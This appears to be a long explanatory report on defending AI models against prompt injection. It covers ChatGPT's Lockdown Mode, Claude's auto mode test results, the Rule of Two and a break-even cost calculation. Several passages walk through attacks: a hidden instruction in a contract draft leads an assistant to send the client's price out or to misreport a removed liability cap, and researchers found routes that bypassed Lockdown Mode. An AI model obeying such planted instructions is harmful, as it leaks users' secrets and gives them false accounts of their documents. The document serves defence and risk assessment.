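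In both cases the designers specified the wrong fixed rule, and it worked as specified. An administrator can find and correct such a mistake, and an attacker can't bring it back by rewording the hostile text. But nobody can inspect a model-based filter to find every sentence that would defeat it. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Organisations should distrust products that promise to "stop" prompt injection, and prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

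Attackers will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so David C recommends recording tool calls and investigating the ones that fail. This can make retrying harder, especially when the attacker has to practise on the victim's own system.

David C concludes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model. One reason for caution is the history of SQL injection, which David C fears companies are repeating with generative AI. Websites adopted databases long before their developers learned to protect them, and a decade of data leaks passed before safer defaults became common.

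### Why most users may not need the restriction

The case against closing outbound channels is much stronger than it was in 2025. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, it published the results of a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison reports that the testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

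Willison would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch an attack that looks like a routine step in the work, such as installing a software package that later turns out to be hostile. His doubt gets some support from the earlier finding in *On Task, Off Track* that attacks work better when their goals resemble the user's own task.

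A test in which every attack fails also doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If each attack had a 0.4% chance of working, all 720 independent attempts would still fail in about one of every 18 such tests. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The result shows that attacks on this product have become difficult, but it doesn't rule out success by a patient attacker with a valuable target.

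Most people do not face such an attacker. Someone planning a holiday or asking for help with a spreadsheet formula gains a lot from live browsing, and a stranger would gain little from seeing the session. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's restricted mode, Lockdown Mode, "is not meant for everyone" and suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

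This is a good argument against restricting every user by default, but a weaker one for leaving channels open in the contract review, where the other side has a strong motive to learn the client's price and the assistant can work without sending anything. The choice should depend on the work, and a break-even calculation can help in cases between these two.

Closing a channel also prevents accidental leaks, which better resistance to hostile text does not. For example, a search query can reveal a laboratory's unpublished idea.

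### When to remove the data or the hostile text instead

Some work needs an open channel. A sales assistant has to email customers, and a researcher following today's news has to visit live websites. In these cases it is often better to keep sensitive data out of the session. An assistant researching a client's competitors on the web may not need the client's confidential files, so the user can run that task with the company's connectors turned off.

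An ordinary Claude chat may have access to private data even when nobody has attached a file, because it can draw on memories of earlier conversations. Willison says this is why such a chat was exposed to Ayush Paul's attack. Turning off the file connector would not have stopped the attack.

If the assistant needs some private data to do its job, the organisation can limit what a thief would gain. Coding assistants often have access to passwords and keys for the systems they work on. Willison recommends giving them keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage. Similarly, the law firm could leave the price memo out of the folder the assistant can read and have the lawyer check the price terms personally. Removing data this way protects against accidents as well as attacks.

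Keeping out hostile text makes sense when the organisation wrote everything the assistant needs to read. For example, a finance team might ask an assistant to prepare a report from the team's own accounts and submit it to a regulator. The session holds sensitive data and needs an outbound channel, but nobody outside the team wrote any of the source material. Unlike closing the channel, keeping out hostile text also prevents an attacker from using hidden instructions to corrupt the report.

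Outside text is hard to keep out reliably because it can enter through systems that look internal. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with Cursor, a coding assistant. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets in the system their developers use to track work. A developer who asked Cursor to look at one of those tickets could expose the assistant to instructions that an outsider had sent by email.

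Cursor replied that users should review each MCP server before installing it and connect only to those with trusted content. Willison thinks this advice is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The advice is realistic for a short, fixed list of documents if someone can vouch for who wrote and edited each one. But a mailbox, a shared drive open to suppliers or a customer database will almost always contain something an outsider wrote.

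## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: what it blocks and what it leaves open

A restricted mode is a setting that turns off or narrows a whole group of outbound channels at once, so an administrator doesn't have to find and close each one. OpenAI built ChatGPT's version, Lockdown Mode, to stop data from leaving, which is the last step of a theft like the one in the contract review.

### Who it is for

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI said at the time that the mode was for a few "highly security-conscious users", such as leaders and security staff at well-known organisations, and that most people did not need it. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-serve Business accounts, which companies set up and run themselves.

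With the June release, OpenAI also widened its description of who might want the mode to include people working with sensitive information, and "moments" when a user would accept fewer features in return for stricter protection. This better fits the lawyer in the contract review, an ordinary commercial lawyer whom few people would call a prominent target. The other side would still like to know the client's lowest price, and the lawyer may need the protection for only one afternoon.

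### What the mode turns off

The restrictions are deterministic, and the table shows how each feature changes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | ChatGPT can open only stored copies of pages | Search, though results may be limited, out of date or missing |
| Web images | ChatGPT does not fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers | Uploading images and generating new ones |
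| Deep Research | Off | Nothing |
| Agent Mode | Off | Nothing |
| Canvas networking | Users cannot let code written in Canvas connect to the network | Canvas without a network connection |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Analysis of files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | Live access and write actions are off where they conflict with the mode's protections | Some use of data that ChatGPT has already copied |
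| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose | Whatever they have allowed |

Lockdown Mode blocks live pages and web images because requesting them contacts a server that an attacker might control. Stored pages partly replace live ones.

Deep Research and Agent Mode have no such substitute. Deep Research reads many sources and writes a report from them, and Agent Mode carries out tasks for the user, for example in a web browser. OpenAI turns a feature off entirely when it cannot offer "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". A browser agent is hard to make safe in this sense because it acts on live websites, and every form it fills in sends data out.

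Deep Research can use connected apps as well as websites, so it may read a confidential file and then search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe a February update that lets users focus its research on particular websites, but OpenAI still turns Deep Research off entirely in Lockdown Mode.

Canvas is a panel beside the conversation where ChatGPT writes and edits documents and code. Normally, a user can approve network access for that code. Lockdown Mode removes this option, so a user who doesn't read a warning properly can't grant access by mistake.

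A file download can leak data if the model writes the URL. In Lockdown Mode, the user can instead download the file in their own browser and upload it, which takes an extra minute but means the model doesn't make the request.

Under these restrictions, ChatGPT "loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The lawyer loses little, because comparing two contracts requires neither feature.

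### Apps on personal accounts

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that would change something in them when either conflicts with its protections. OpenAI doesn't give a full list of conflicting actions, so users may have to find out by trying. The Finances feature and shopping agents are unavailable.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported in June that ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode could still use data it had already synced from a connected service. The mode was also incompatible with Developer Mode, which people use to build and test their own MCP connections. Someone who works alone therefore has little to configure and gets a fairly strict setting.

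That person can also turn the mode off for one chat by selecting a label in the message box, while their other chats stay restricted. This is convenient when someone needs a single live page, but dangerous halfway through sensitive work. If the lawyer has already uploaded the other side's draft and the price memo, then turns the mode off to look at a company's website, the assistant gains a live connection while the hidden instruction and the client's price are still in the conversation.

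### Apps in managed workspaces

A managed workspace is an organisation's own ChatGPT environment, such as an Enterprise or Edu account. An administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role there and assigns people or groups to it. OpenAI lets administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, those people can still use, because some essential work depends on apps.

A careless choice can reopen a channel for leaks even with Lockdown Mode on. Suppose the law firm connects its calendar and lets ChatGPT create meetings. If the firm's other settings allow outside guests, the assistant could put a line from the price memo into an invitation and send it to an outsider.

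In March, OpenAI added actions of this kind to its Google and Microsoft apps, such as drafting emails, creating documents and setting up meetings. They stay off until an administrator enables them. That default is sensible, but an administrator who enables calendar actions for the whole company may overlook the deal team. OpenAI publishes a ranking of app actions by risk to help administrators decide which to enable.

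A member can use an app to act on a file only if their role permits the app, the particular action is turned on, and they have permission to open the file in the source system. If one role allows a capability and the Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies until a workspace owner removes the person from the Lockdown Mode role. A lawyer who joins a second team with looser settings therefore keeps the protection.

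In October, OpenAI retired the sync connectors that administrators managed, which had let ChatGPT search an index of company files and were one of the safer options available to administrators. It now directs workspaces to its live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Some Enterprise workspaces have new controls over the content that live apps can reach, but a firm that built its Lockdown Mode role around the old index should review that role.

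### What stays the same

Lockdown Mode does not affect file uploads. The lawyer can still put the other side's draft and the client's confidential files into one chat, as the contract review requires. An attacker's instructions in the draft can therefore still reach ChatGPT.

Memory also works the same way in Lockdown Mode. If memory is on, ChatGPT may save a detail from a restricted chat and use it in a later one where the mode is off. Someone handling a client's secrets should check the memory setting as well.

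Users can still share conversations. This takes a deliberate act, but sharing one with the wrong person would disclose its contents. Administrators can restrict many of these features separately.

The mode also doesn't change whether OpenAI uses someone's chats to train its models. If a consultant with a personal account turns on Lockdown Mode before uploading a client's file, OpenAI may still use that file for training.

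Lockdown Mode doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer can therefore have a restricted ChatGPT and an unrestricted Codex, and if both can read the same confidential code, the firm has protected it only in ChatGPT.

### The contract review with Lockdown Mode on

OpenAI says it designed Lockdown Mode to "substantially reduce the risk" of data theft through prompt injection, but it cannot guarantee that the mode will prevent all theft. Data could still escape through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. Hidden instructions can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT will recognise or ignore them.

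Suppose the lawyer turns on Lockdown Mode, uploads the other side's draft, the client's earlier drafts and the price memo, and asks for a comparison. ChatGPT reads the instruction hidden in the other side's draft. If the model follows the instruction and tries to send the price to a website, it cannot browse the live web, fetch an image from the attacker's server, start Agent Mode or run Canvas code that connects to the network. The price stays in the conversation as long as the firm has not enabled an app that can send data outside it.

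The lawyer could still leak information from the price memo by accident. OpenAI does not list links among the features that Lockdown Mode disables, so a link in the answer might contain data that a click would send. ChatGPT's ordinary protections against this remain in place, but the lawyer should be wary of unexpected links. If the lawyer asks for a draft reply to the other side, the model could include something from the memo it has read, with or without a hidden instruction, so the lawyer has to read the draft carefully before sending it.

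The comparison may also be wrong. Suppose the previous draft capped the client's liability at the value of the contract, and the new one removes the cap. A hidden instruction to treat this as a change of wording with no legal effect could lead ChatGPT to list the clause under minor edits, where a lawyer who reads only the major changes would miss it.

Lockdown Mode has worked as intended in this case, since no data has left. But the client could lose more from unlimited liability than from revealing its lowest price. The lawyer can guard against this with an ordinary document-comparison program, which marks every changed word without interpreting the text.

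### Channels missing from the list

The security firm Check Point found two flaws that let data leave ChatGPT by routes its restrictions did not cover. OpenAI fixed one in February 2026 and the other, which worked even with Lockdown Mode on, in September. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had misused the February flaw. Check Point's head of research, Eli Smadja, attributed the September flaw to a weakness in another feature of the application that gave data a way around the restrictions (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

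Lockdown Mode mostly works by turning off or narrowing a list of features. Deterministic software can enforce each restriction reliably, but that does not mean the list is complete. If the designers overlooked a channel, data can leave through it even when every restriction works correctly.

A list like this also goes out of date as the product changes. Six days after launching Lockdown Mode, OpenAI added interactive code previews to ChatGPT. By October, Enterprise customers could use ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser and use connected apps, and a ChatGPT assistant that replies in Slack and Microsoft Teams. They could also use Sites to build and publish websites, although public publishing was off by default.

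OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode mentions none of these additions. The mode may cover some of them, and administrators have separate controls for several. A firm should still ask OpenAI about each one before letting people who handle sensitive files use it.

The firm can also test the restrictions by putting a harmless page on its own web server, asking a restricted ChatGPT account to open it, and checking the server's log for a request. A request would reveal a gap, but the absence of one would not prove that every channel is closed.

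Managed workspaces have a safer rule for apps: members can use only those an administrator has allowed. An organisation can apply the same principle to destinations. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested simple agents that held a secret and read hostile web pages. An allowlist of destinations stopped every attack, because it did not depend on the model or on a filter recognising the secret. The allowlist would also block legitimate messages to unlisted addresses, so it suits work with a few known destinations.

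### What the mode implies about ordinary ChatGPT

When Lockdown Mode became available for personal accounts, Willison wrote that it "looks really good to me", partly because its restrictions are deterministic. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks".

OpenAI's own announcement supports him. In it, OpenAI said that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some of them. In June, The Decoder found that OpenAI was telling users prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". OpenAI has since changed the wording to "a known security risk", which doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

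Rahman and Kim's results are more reassuring about the default settings. They tried their attacks on the ordinary ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret, and it leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The most effective versions of the attacks had worked every time against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, run outside ChatGPT. The researchers could not tell which of the product's defences stopped the attacks.

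The test included no connectors, so it did not cover an assistant that can search a firm's files. Its 48 failed attempts also don't rule out that a small share of attempts would succeed, and the same is true of the 720 failed attempts against Claude's auto mode.

OpenAI's view that most users do not need Lockdown Mode is compatible with Willison's inference. Ordinary ChatGPT may resist most attacks and still fail against a persistent attacker, but few users face one.

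The Decoder called the mode "a band-aid, not a fix for prompt injections", which is accurate because the model remains just as easy to deceive. But a firm that mainly fears disclosure can still benefit a great deal from blocking the routes by which data could leave.

### The precedent on phones

Apple gave the same name to a similar iPhone and iPad setting in 2022, meant to protect activists, dissidents, journalists and other likely targets from spyware (Fortune, 2022). It disables or limits features that attackers had used to break in, including attachments, link previews and incoming calls. Apple called it "an extreme, optional level of security" for the "very few". OpenAI took the same approach in February, with a strict setting that most people would leave off.

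Apple's Lockdown Mode appears to have worked well. According to heise online's *Apple*, the company says it knows of no successful attack on a device in Lockdown Mode by mercenary spyware, the kind that firms sell to governments. SC Media's *Apple* reports that Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, documented successful attacks on iPhones with the Pegasus and Predator spyware, but neither could get through Lockdown Mode.

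This record covers only discovered attacks, and good spyware is hard to discover. It also doesn't show how often attackers tried to break into devices with the mode on. Still, many of Apple's intended users face skilled, well-funded attackers, so several years without a known failure is good evidence that turning off exposed features can help.

The evidence applies only partly to ChatGPT. Apple's mode is designed to keep the attacker out of the device, whereas OpenAI's mode lets hostile text in and is meant to stop data from leaving. An attacker can therefore still corrupt ChatGPT's answer even when the mode works as intended. Researchers also found a way around OpenAI's mode within its first year.

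Both settings help only if people turn them on in time. Apple alerts users it believes spyware has targeted, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* advises anyone who receives an alert to switch on Lockdown Mode. A lawyer is unlikely to be warned that the other side's draft contains a hidden instruction, so the firm has to decide whether to use ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode based on the kind of work, before anyone opens the file.

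## What restriction costs, and how to weigh it

An assistant whose outbound channels are closed may give facts that are outdated or that nobody can check. Some tasks become impossible, and others take longer because the user has to copy material in by hand. Staff who lose patience may move the work to a tool their employer hasn't approved.

In the post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey of OpenAI accepts that Lockdown Mode has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" but gives no figures. Several tests from 2026 measure what models lose without web search or other tools.

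### Accuracy with and without search

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions in February 2026 about news the BBC had published that day. They asked the US and Canadian questions both with and without web search. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest GPT-5.6 model, judge claims about facts that had changed since its training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive.

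Two other comparisons used facts that change more slowly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. Some questions required looking up a substance in the official list, and others came from an industry training course. R&D World (2026) collected developers' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

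| Test | Model | Correct without search or tools | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day news | Commercial chatbots | 51–61% | 89–97% |
| Claims about facts that changed after training | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| Dangerous goods, look-ups | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| Dangerous goods, look-ups | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Dangerous goods, course questions | GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.6% | 53.2% |
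| Dangerous goods, course questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 51.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

Removing search reduces accuracy most on recent facts. When Luna had to judge claims as true or false without search, it did little better than guessing. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions instead, Luna got 23.3% right from memory and 93.5% with search. In the news test, which asked 25 questions a day, xAI's Grok 4 made fewer than one error a day with search and about 12 without it.

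The drop on Humanity's Last Exam is smaller, probably because few of its answers go out of date. That comparison also covered more tools than search. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the test, Anthropic let an earlier Mythos model run code as well as search and fetch pages. An assistant can still run code without network access, so a restricted session would keep part of the gain.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search helps strong models only a little in spotting factual errors, and helps weaker models more. An organisation that pays for the best model may therefore catch almost as many errors with search blocked, except in claims about events after the model was trained, which its training data can't cover.

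On the dangerous-goods course questions, search made almost no difference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. Search also multiplied Sonnet's running costs by 194 on those questions and by 538 on the look-ups. For some work, then, turning search off saves money without making the results worse.

All these tests compare full access with none. A mode that lets the assistant read stored pages, as Lockdown Mode does, should reduce performance less than the table suggests. Stored pages from last month would correct many of Luna's errors but wouldn't help with this morning's news.

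Chatbots also still make many errors when they can search. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested scored 16 to 17 points lower on average when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from five options. When a question about the news contained a false detail, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, even with search on.

### How often models guess

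A missing fact does less harm if the model admits that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether models do this with hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. The models answer from memory because Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *AA-Omniscience* to be "Independent of context or tools". The results therefore apply to a session with no browsing and no documents to consult.

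Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it failed to answer correctly. The firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

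A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much either, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%.

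For restricted work, an organisation may do better with a model that has slightly less factual knowledge but flags gaps in it more often, provided someone is available to look up what is missing. A user who can't click through to a source can't easily tell whether the model has made up a fact.

### Copying sources in by hand

A user can recover much of what search provides by finding the source in an ordinary browser and pasting it into the session. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much this helps by asking 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and which medicines it subsidises. The models answered from memory, then again with the exact rule supplied.

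From memory, the models got between 51.5% and 92.7% right. With the rule supplied, every model scored at least 90% on the questions where Epstein could compare the two. Ten of the models also answered the questions with live web search in July and scored between 84% and 95%. The scoring changed between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but pasting in the right text seems to work about as well as search.

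Many of the errors came from old rules. Epstein could classify 153 of the wrong answers that models gave from memory in July, and 66% of those repeated an Australian rule that had since changed. On one question about a recent vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong from memory, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. All 28 answered correctly once they had the text.

Pasting can even work better than search, because a model that searches may not read the pages it finds. In 53.6% of Walters and colleagues' trials, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening any page. In one of them, it cited an old article on PayPal's own site and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, five months after someone else had taken over.

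The researchers also gave three smaller models 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to search, it accepted 14 of the 50, but it accepted none when the right page was in the prompt. Having the page reduced the number gpt-oss-20b accepted from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page, half as many as when it had to search.

The drawback of supplying sources by hand is that somebody has to know which source matters and choose the current version. Epstein's answer key for a question on rheumatic fever relied on a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current duration of treatment from memory and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key in October. A doctor who pasted in the 2017 text would have given the assistant an outdated rule.

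### Which work loses least and most

Restrictions have very little effect on summarising, redrafting, translating or comparing documents that the user supplies, because the documents contain nearly everything the assistant needs. The contract review is this kind of task.

Such work can still go wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. A model passes a task only if its answer meets all of the experts' criteria, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2%. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass about a third of the tasks. The low score could therefore reflect answers that are mostly correct but contain a mistake somewhere, and turning on web search wouldn't fix those mistakes.

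Restriction hinders work more when it depends on a few known outside facts. If the draft contract cites a regulation, the lawyer can look it up and paste it in within a few minutes. This extra work grows with the number of facts and how quickly they change.

Of the tasks that remain possible under restriction, research that needs current information suffers most. An analyst studying a competitor doesn't know in advance which pages will matter, so finding and copying them by hand means doing most of the research without the assistant. Stored pages help with the competitor's history but may miss a price cut it announced yesterday.

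Restrictions can stop an assistant from completing tasks that span several systems. Suppose an assistant reads a complaint in a mailbox, finds the order in a sales database, issues a refund and writes to the customer. With write actions off, it can do little more than gather the facts and draft the reply, and an employee has to do the rest. An assistant without computer control can't attempt any of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test in which models operate a computer. R&D World lists a score of 85.0% for Mythos 5 on that test.

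The number of systems an assistant uses matters less than what it does in them. If it only has to collect figures from three trusted company databases, the organisation may be able to give it read-only access to those databases and block everything else. The employee would notice little difference.

### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

A firm's restrictions don't apply in personal chatbot accounts, so they can backfire if annoyed staff move their work there.

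Surveys suggest people do this readily. Gartner, which sells research and advice to employers, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in early 2026. Dynamic Business reports that 88% of those whose employers provided AI tools also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time. BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US. According to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved, and 58% of those people relied on free versions.

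Other surveys give lower figures. In a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, up to a third of 6,000 employees at large organisations used AI without oversight from their IT department (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), written for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools, gives 27% for government professionals. It isn't surprising that the figures range from 27% to 88%, since the surveys asked different people about different things and a personal tool isn't always a forbidden one.

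Employees' reasons for using unapproved tools are more useful here than the totals. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* describes a study by TrustedTech, a software reseller, in which employees said they used these tools because the approved ones did not meet their needs or because they had none. Most said they understood the risks. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* draws the same conclusion from a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a security news site. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in the BlackFog survey considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option.

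Senior people seem to use unapproved AI the most. TrustedTech found that 65% of decision-makers used it, compared with 31% of other staff, and Cybernews found 93% among executives and senior managers. They often handle unannounced deals and personnel files, so their habits matter more than the average employee's.

Nearly all these companies sell products that an alarming result would help to sell. A bigger problem is that none of the surveys compares staff whose assistant has its outbound tools off with similar staff whose assistant has them on. Some of the unapproved use comes from people with no approved tool. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that many employees in the Lenovo survey said their employer supplied neither tools nor training. But Gartner's 88% comes from people who already had an approved tool, so leaving every feature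 on wouldn't end unapproved use either.

The surveys therefore suggest that a strict default is likely to push some work elsewhere, but they can't show how much. An organisation can estimate this by restricting one team first and comparing the change in its visits to consumer AI sites with the change for a similar, unrestricted team. Network logs will miss what people do on their own phones, so the organisation should also ask staff about that use.

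### A break-even calculation

An organisation can compare the cost of restriction with the theft it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker steals data in one session if the tools stay open, and *L* the loss from such a theft. The average loss per open session is then *p* × *L*. If restriction removes a share *r* of that risk, it saves *r* × *p* × *L* per session. Restriction costs *c* per session, so it pays when

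*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

The share *r* is less than 1 because some channels stay open or go unnoticed, even in Lockdown Mode.

The numbers in these worked examples are invented. Suppose restriction costs $10 a session and removes 90% of the risk of a theft that would cost $500,000. Restriction is then worth the money if a theft would otherwise happen in more than one session in 45,000. If a theft would cost only $5,000, the threshold rises to one session in 450.

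Whether $10 is reasonable depends on how much time the assistant saves. More than half of the people in the TrustedTech study said AI saved them at least three hours a week. Someone who saves exactly three hours over 30 sessions saves six minutes a session, worth $10 if an hour of their time costs $100. At worst, restrictions eliminate that saving and the person does the work unaided. Ten dollars is therefore a fairly high estimate of what such a person loses, although a specialist who uses the assistant for long research tasks could lose far more.

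Restrictions can cause errors as well as lost time. If turning off search makes the assistant wrong in an extra 10% of sessions, and each mistake costs $200 to fix, *c* rises by $20. In a clinic, one outdated dose could do much more harm than a $200 mistake, so a doctor who restricts the assistant should also give it the current guideline.

Most organisations can't estimate *p* directly, but they can split it into the chance that a session contains an attack and the chance that the attack works. Developers publish figures for the second, which are now around 1% or lower for the best models in many tests. The last column of the table assumes 1%.

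| Invented case | *c* | *L* | Restriction pays if thefts would exceed | Which means attacks in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review with a valuable secret | $10 | $500,000 | 1 session in 45,000 | 1 session in 450 |
| Routine work with minor data | $10 | $5,000 | 1 session in 450 | 1 session in 4.5 |
| Live market research using a secret file | $200 | $500,000 | 1 session in 2,250 | 1 session in 22.5 |

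A manager can judge whether the rates in the last column are plausible. It seems very unlikely that more than a fifth of routine documents contain an attack aimed at the firm's data, so the AI should keep its tools for routine work. An attack in one contract in 450 is much harder to rule out when the other side would profit from knowing the client's price. The market research is a closer call, and the firm might do better to leave the secret file out of the session.

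The answer can change considerably if staff switch to unapproved tools. Suppose 30% of the contract reviews move to personal accounts that are just as open to theft. Restriction then removes 63% of the risk instead of 90%, and the threshold rises from one session in 45,000 to about one in 31,500. If each moved review also causes an average of $100 of harm, because the firm has disclosed client data to a provider it has no contract with, that adds $30 to *c*. The threshold then rises to about one in 7,900. With these numbers, keeping staff in the approved product matters more than saving them a few minutes.

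The formula leaves out accidental leaks, which closing outbound channels also prevents. An organisation worried about them should add the expected loss from them to the savings, which makes restriction worthwhile at a lower *p*.

### Where the calculation can mislead

An organisation can learn very little about *p* from a good record. After 1,000 open sessions without a theft, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is more than a hundred times the threshold for the contract review. Showing that the rate is below one in 45,000 would take about 135,000 sessions without a theft, and the firm would have to be sure it hadn't missed any thefts.

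A rate measured this year may also rise once someone publishes an attack that works, or fall when the vendor releases a better model. And *p* tends to rise with *L*, because people put more effort into stealing valuable secrets. A company-wide average will therefore be too low for the deal team and too high for staff who handle nothing sensitive.

The formula also treats sessions separately, although one hostile document can reach many of them. Suppose a supplier's standard terms contain a hidden instruction, and 200 employees open them in the same week. With a 1% success rate, the firm should expect two thefts. But the employees use the same model on the same text, so the attack may fail in all 200 sessions or succeed in nearly all. If one such document in 100 works every time and the rest fail, the average is still two thefts per document, but the 200 thefts happen together and, at $500,000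 each, cost the firm $100 million.

A company that could absorb an occasional loss of $500,000 might not survive that week, so it has reason to restrict at a lower *p* than the formula gives, especially for documents that circulate widely. The loss is smaller if every session holds the same secret, because an attacker gains little by stealing it twice.

The loss may also fall on someone other than whoever decides on the restrictions. In the contract review, the firm has to work under the restrictions, but the client is harmed if the other side learns its lowest price. A firm that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low and leave the tools unrestricted too often. It should include the client's potential losses, even if the client would never find out how the other side learned the price.

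No saving justifies a disclosure that breaches a legal duty, so a hospital can't defend unlawfully disclosing patient records by pointing out that open tools saved its staff $10 a session. Where the law asks for reasonable precautions, whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on its cost, and the calculation can help a hospital explain its choice. Where the law or a contract forbids sending the data to an outsider, the hospital has to close the channel or keep the data out of the session, whatever value of *p* it assumes.

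## Rules based on which capabilities are combined

Under the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session unless someone supervises it. An administrator checks which of the three the agent has. Unlike a break-even calculation, the rule doesn't require an estimate of the chance of theft, which most organisations can't make.

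### The three properties

Meta gives each property a letter:

- A: the agent can process untrusted input, such as a web page or an email from a stranger.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data. This includes company secrets, source code and the settings of live systems.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database record or a list of payees.

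If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent must not run on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

Meta intends the rule to last until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which they can't yet do. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes one of its 2026 models as still susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent. The rule doesn't include a success rate at which organisations could drop it.

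Meta took the form of the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) quotes Chromium's 2019 version, under which developers should combine no more than two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's developers can often comply by using a safer language, without taking anything away from the user, but an agent's developers have no such easy choice because users may want all three of Meta's properties.

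### The eight combinations

The table applies the rule to every combination.

| A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: change or send | Example | Verdict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Suggesting names for a product | Allowed | A poor answer |
| Yes | No | No | Summarising a public article | Allowed | A hidden instruction distorts the summary |
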